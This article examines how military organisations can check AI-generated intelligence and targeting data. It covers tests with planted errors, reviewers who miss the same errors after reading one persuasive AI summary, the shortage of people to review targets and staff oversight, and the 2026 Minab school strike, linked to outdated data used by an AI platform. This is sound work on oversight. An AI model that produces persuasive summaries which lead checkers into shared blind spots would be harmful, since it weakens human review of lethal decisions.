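Without waiting for more research, an organisation can plant errors in practice reports and count how many its reviewers find. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, could get only the report, and the other half the records too. Some reports should be sound, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise look perfect. If one group finds 30 of 40 planted errors, its detection rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points if the results are independent. That is precise enough to reveal a large difference between the groups but not a small one. The organisation must also keep the practice reports away from anyone who might act on them.

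A second reviewer may add little if both reviewers first read the same persuasive AI summary, because they may then miss the same errors. If two people each miss 25% of errors independently, only about 6% will get past both. If they miss the same errors, the combined figure could stay near 25%.

### The case for using AI anyway

American officials want AI because it can speed up battlefield decisions and work through the huge volume of raw intelligence the country collects, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets.

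Checking a thousand targets in a day, at ten minutes each, would take about 167 hours of work, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A large military could assign that many people, and planners can check fixed sites before a war begins. Finding people with the training may be harder. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led early Pentagon AI projects, recalled that he could barely fill targeting jobs as early as 2017, according to The Decoder, but he still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

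Oversight is also understaffed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI output, so for now each organisation's own review matters a great deal.

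People also make terrible mistakes without AI. People accused the Voyager I, and people inferred 3,000 Chinese warheads from a tunnel network. The senators wrote that standards should ensure that no circulated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors, but no review can guarantee that. It would be fairer to compare the harmful errors that get through when people use AI and review the work properly with those that get through when people work without AI.

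The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how hard that comparison can be. A letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) gives a reported toll of at least 175 people, about 120 of them children. It cites press reports that an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site no longer appeared to be a naval facility. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. The three senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. Both accounts could be right if people left an old entry in a database and software then used it.

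Tracing the target to a record would not have been enough at Minab, because the record was out of date. The first step of the procedure therefore includes the record's date. AI could help with this step by comparing every target's entry with later notes and recent images and flagging any conflicts. A reviewer could settle most of those flags in a few minutes by opening the note, so a false alarm would waste little time.
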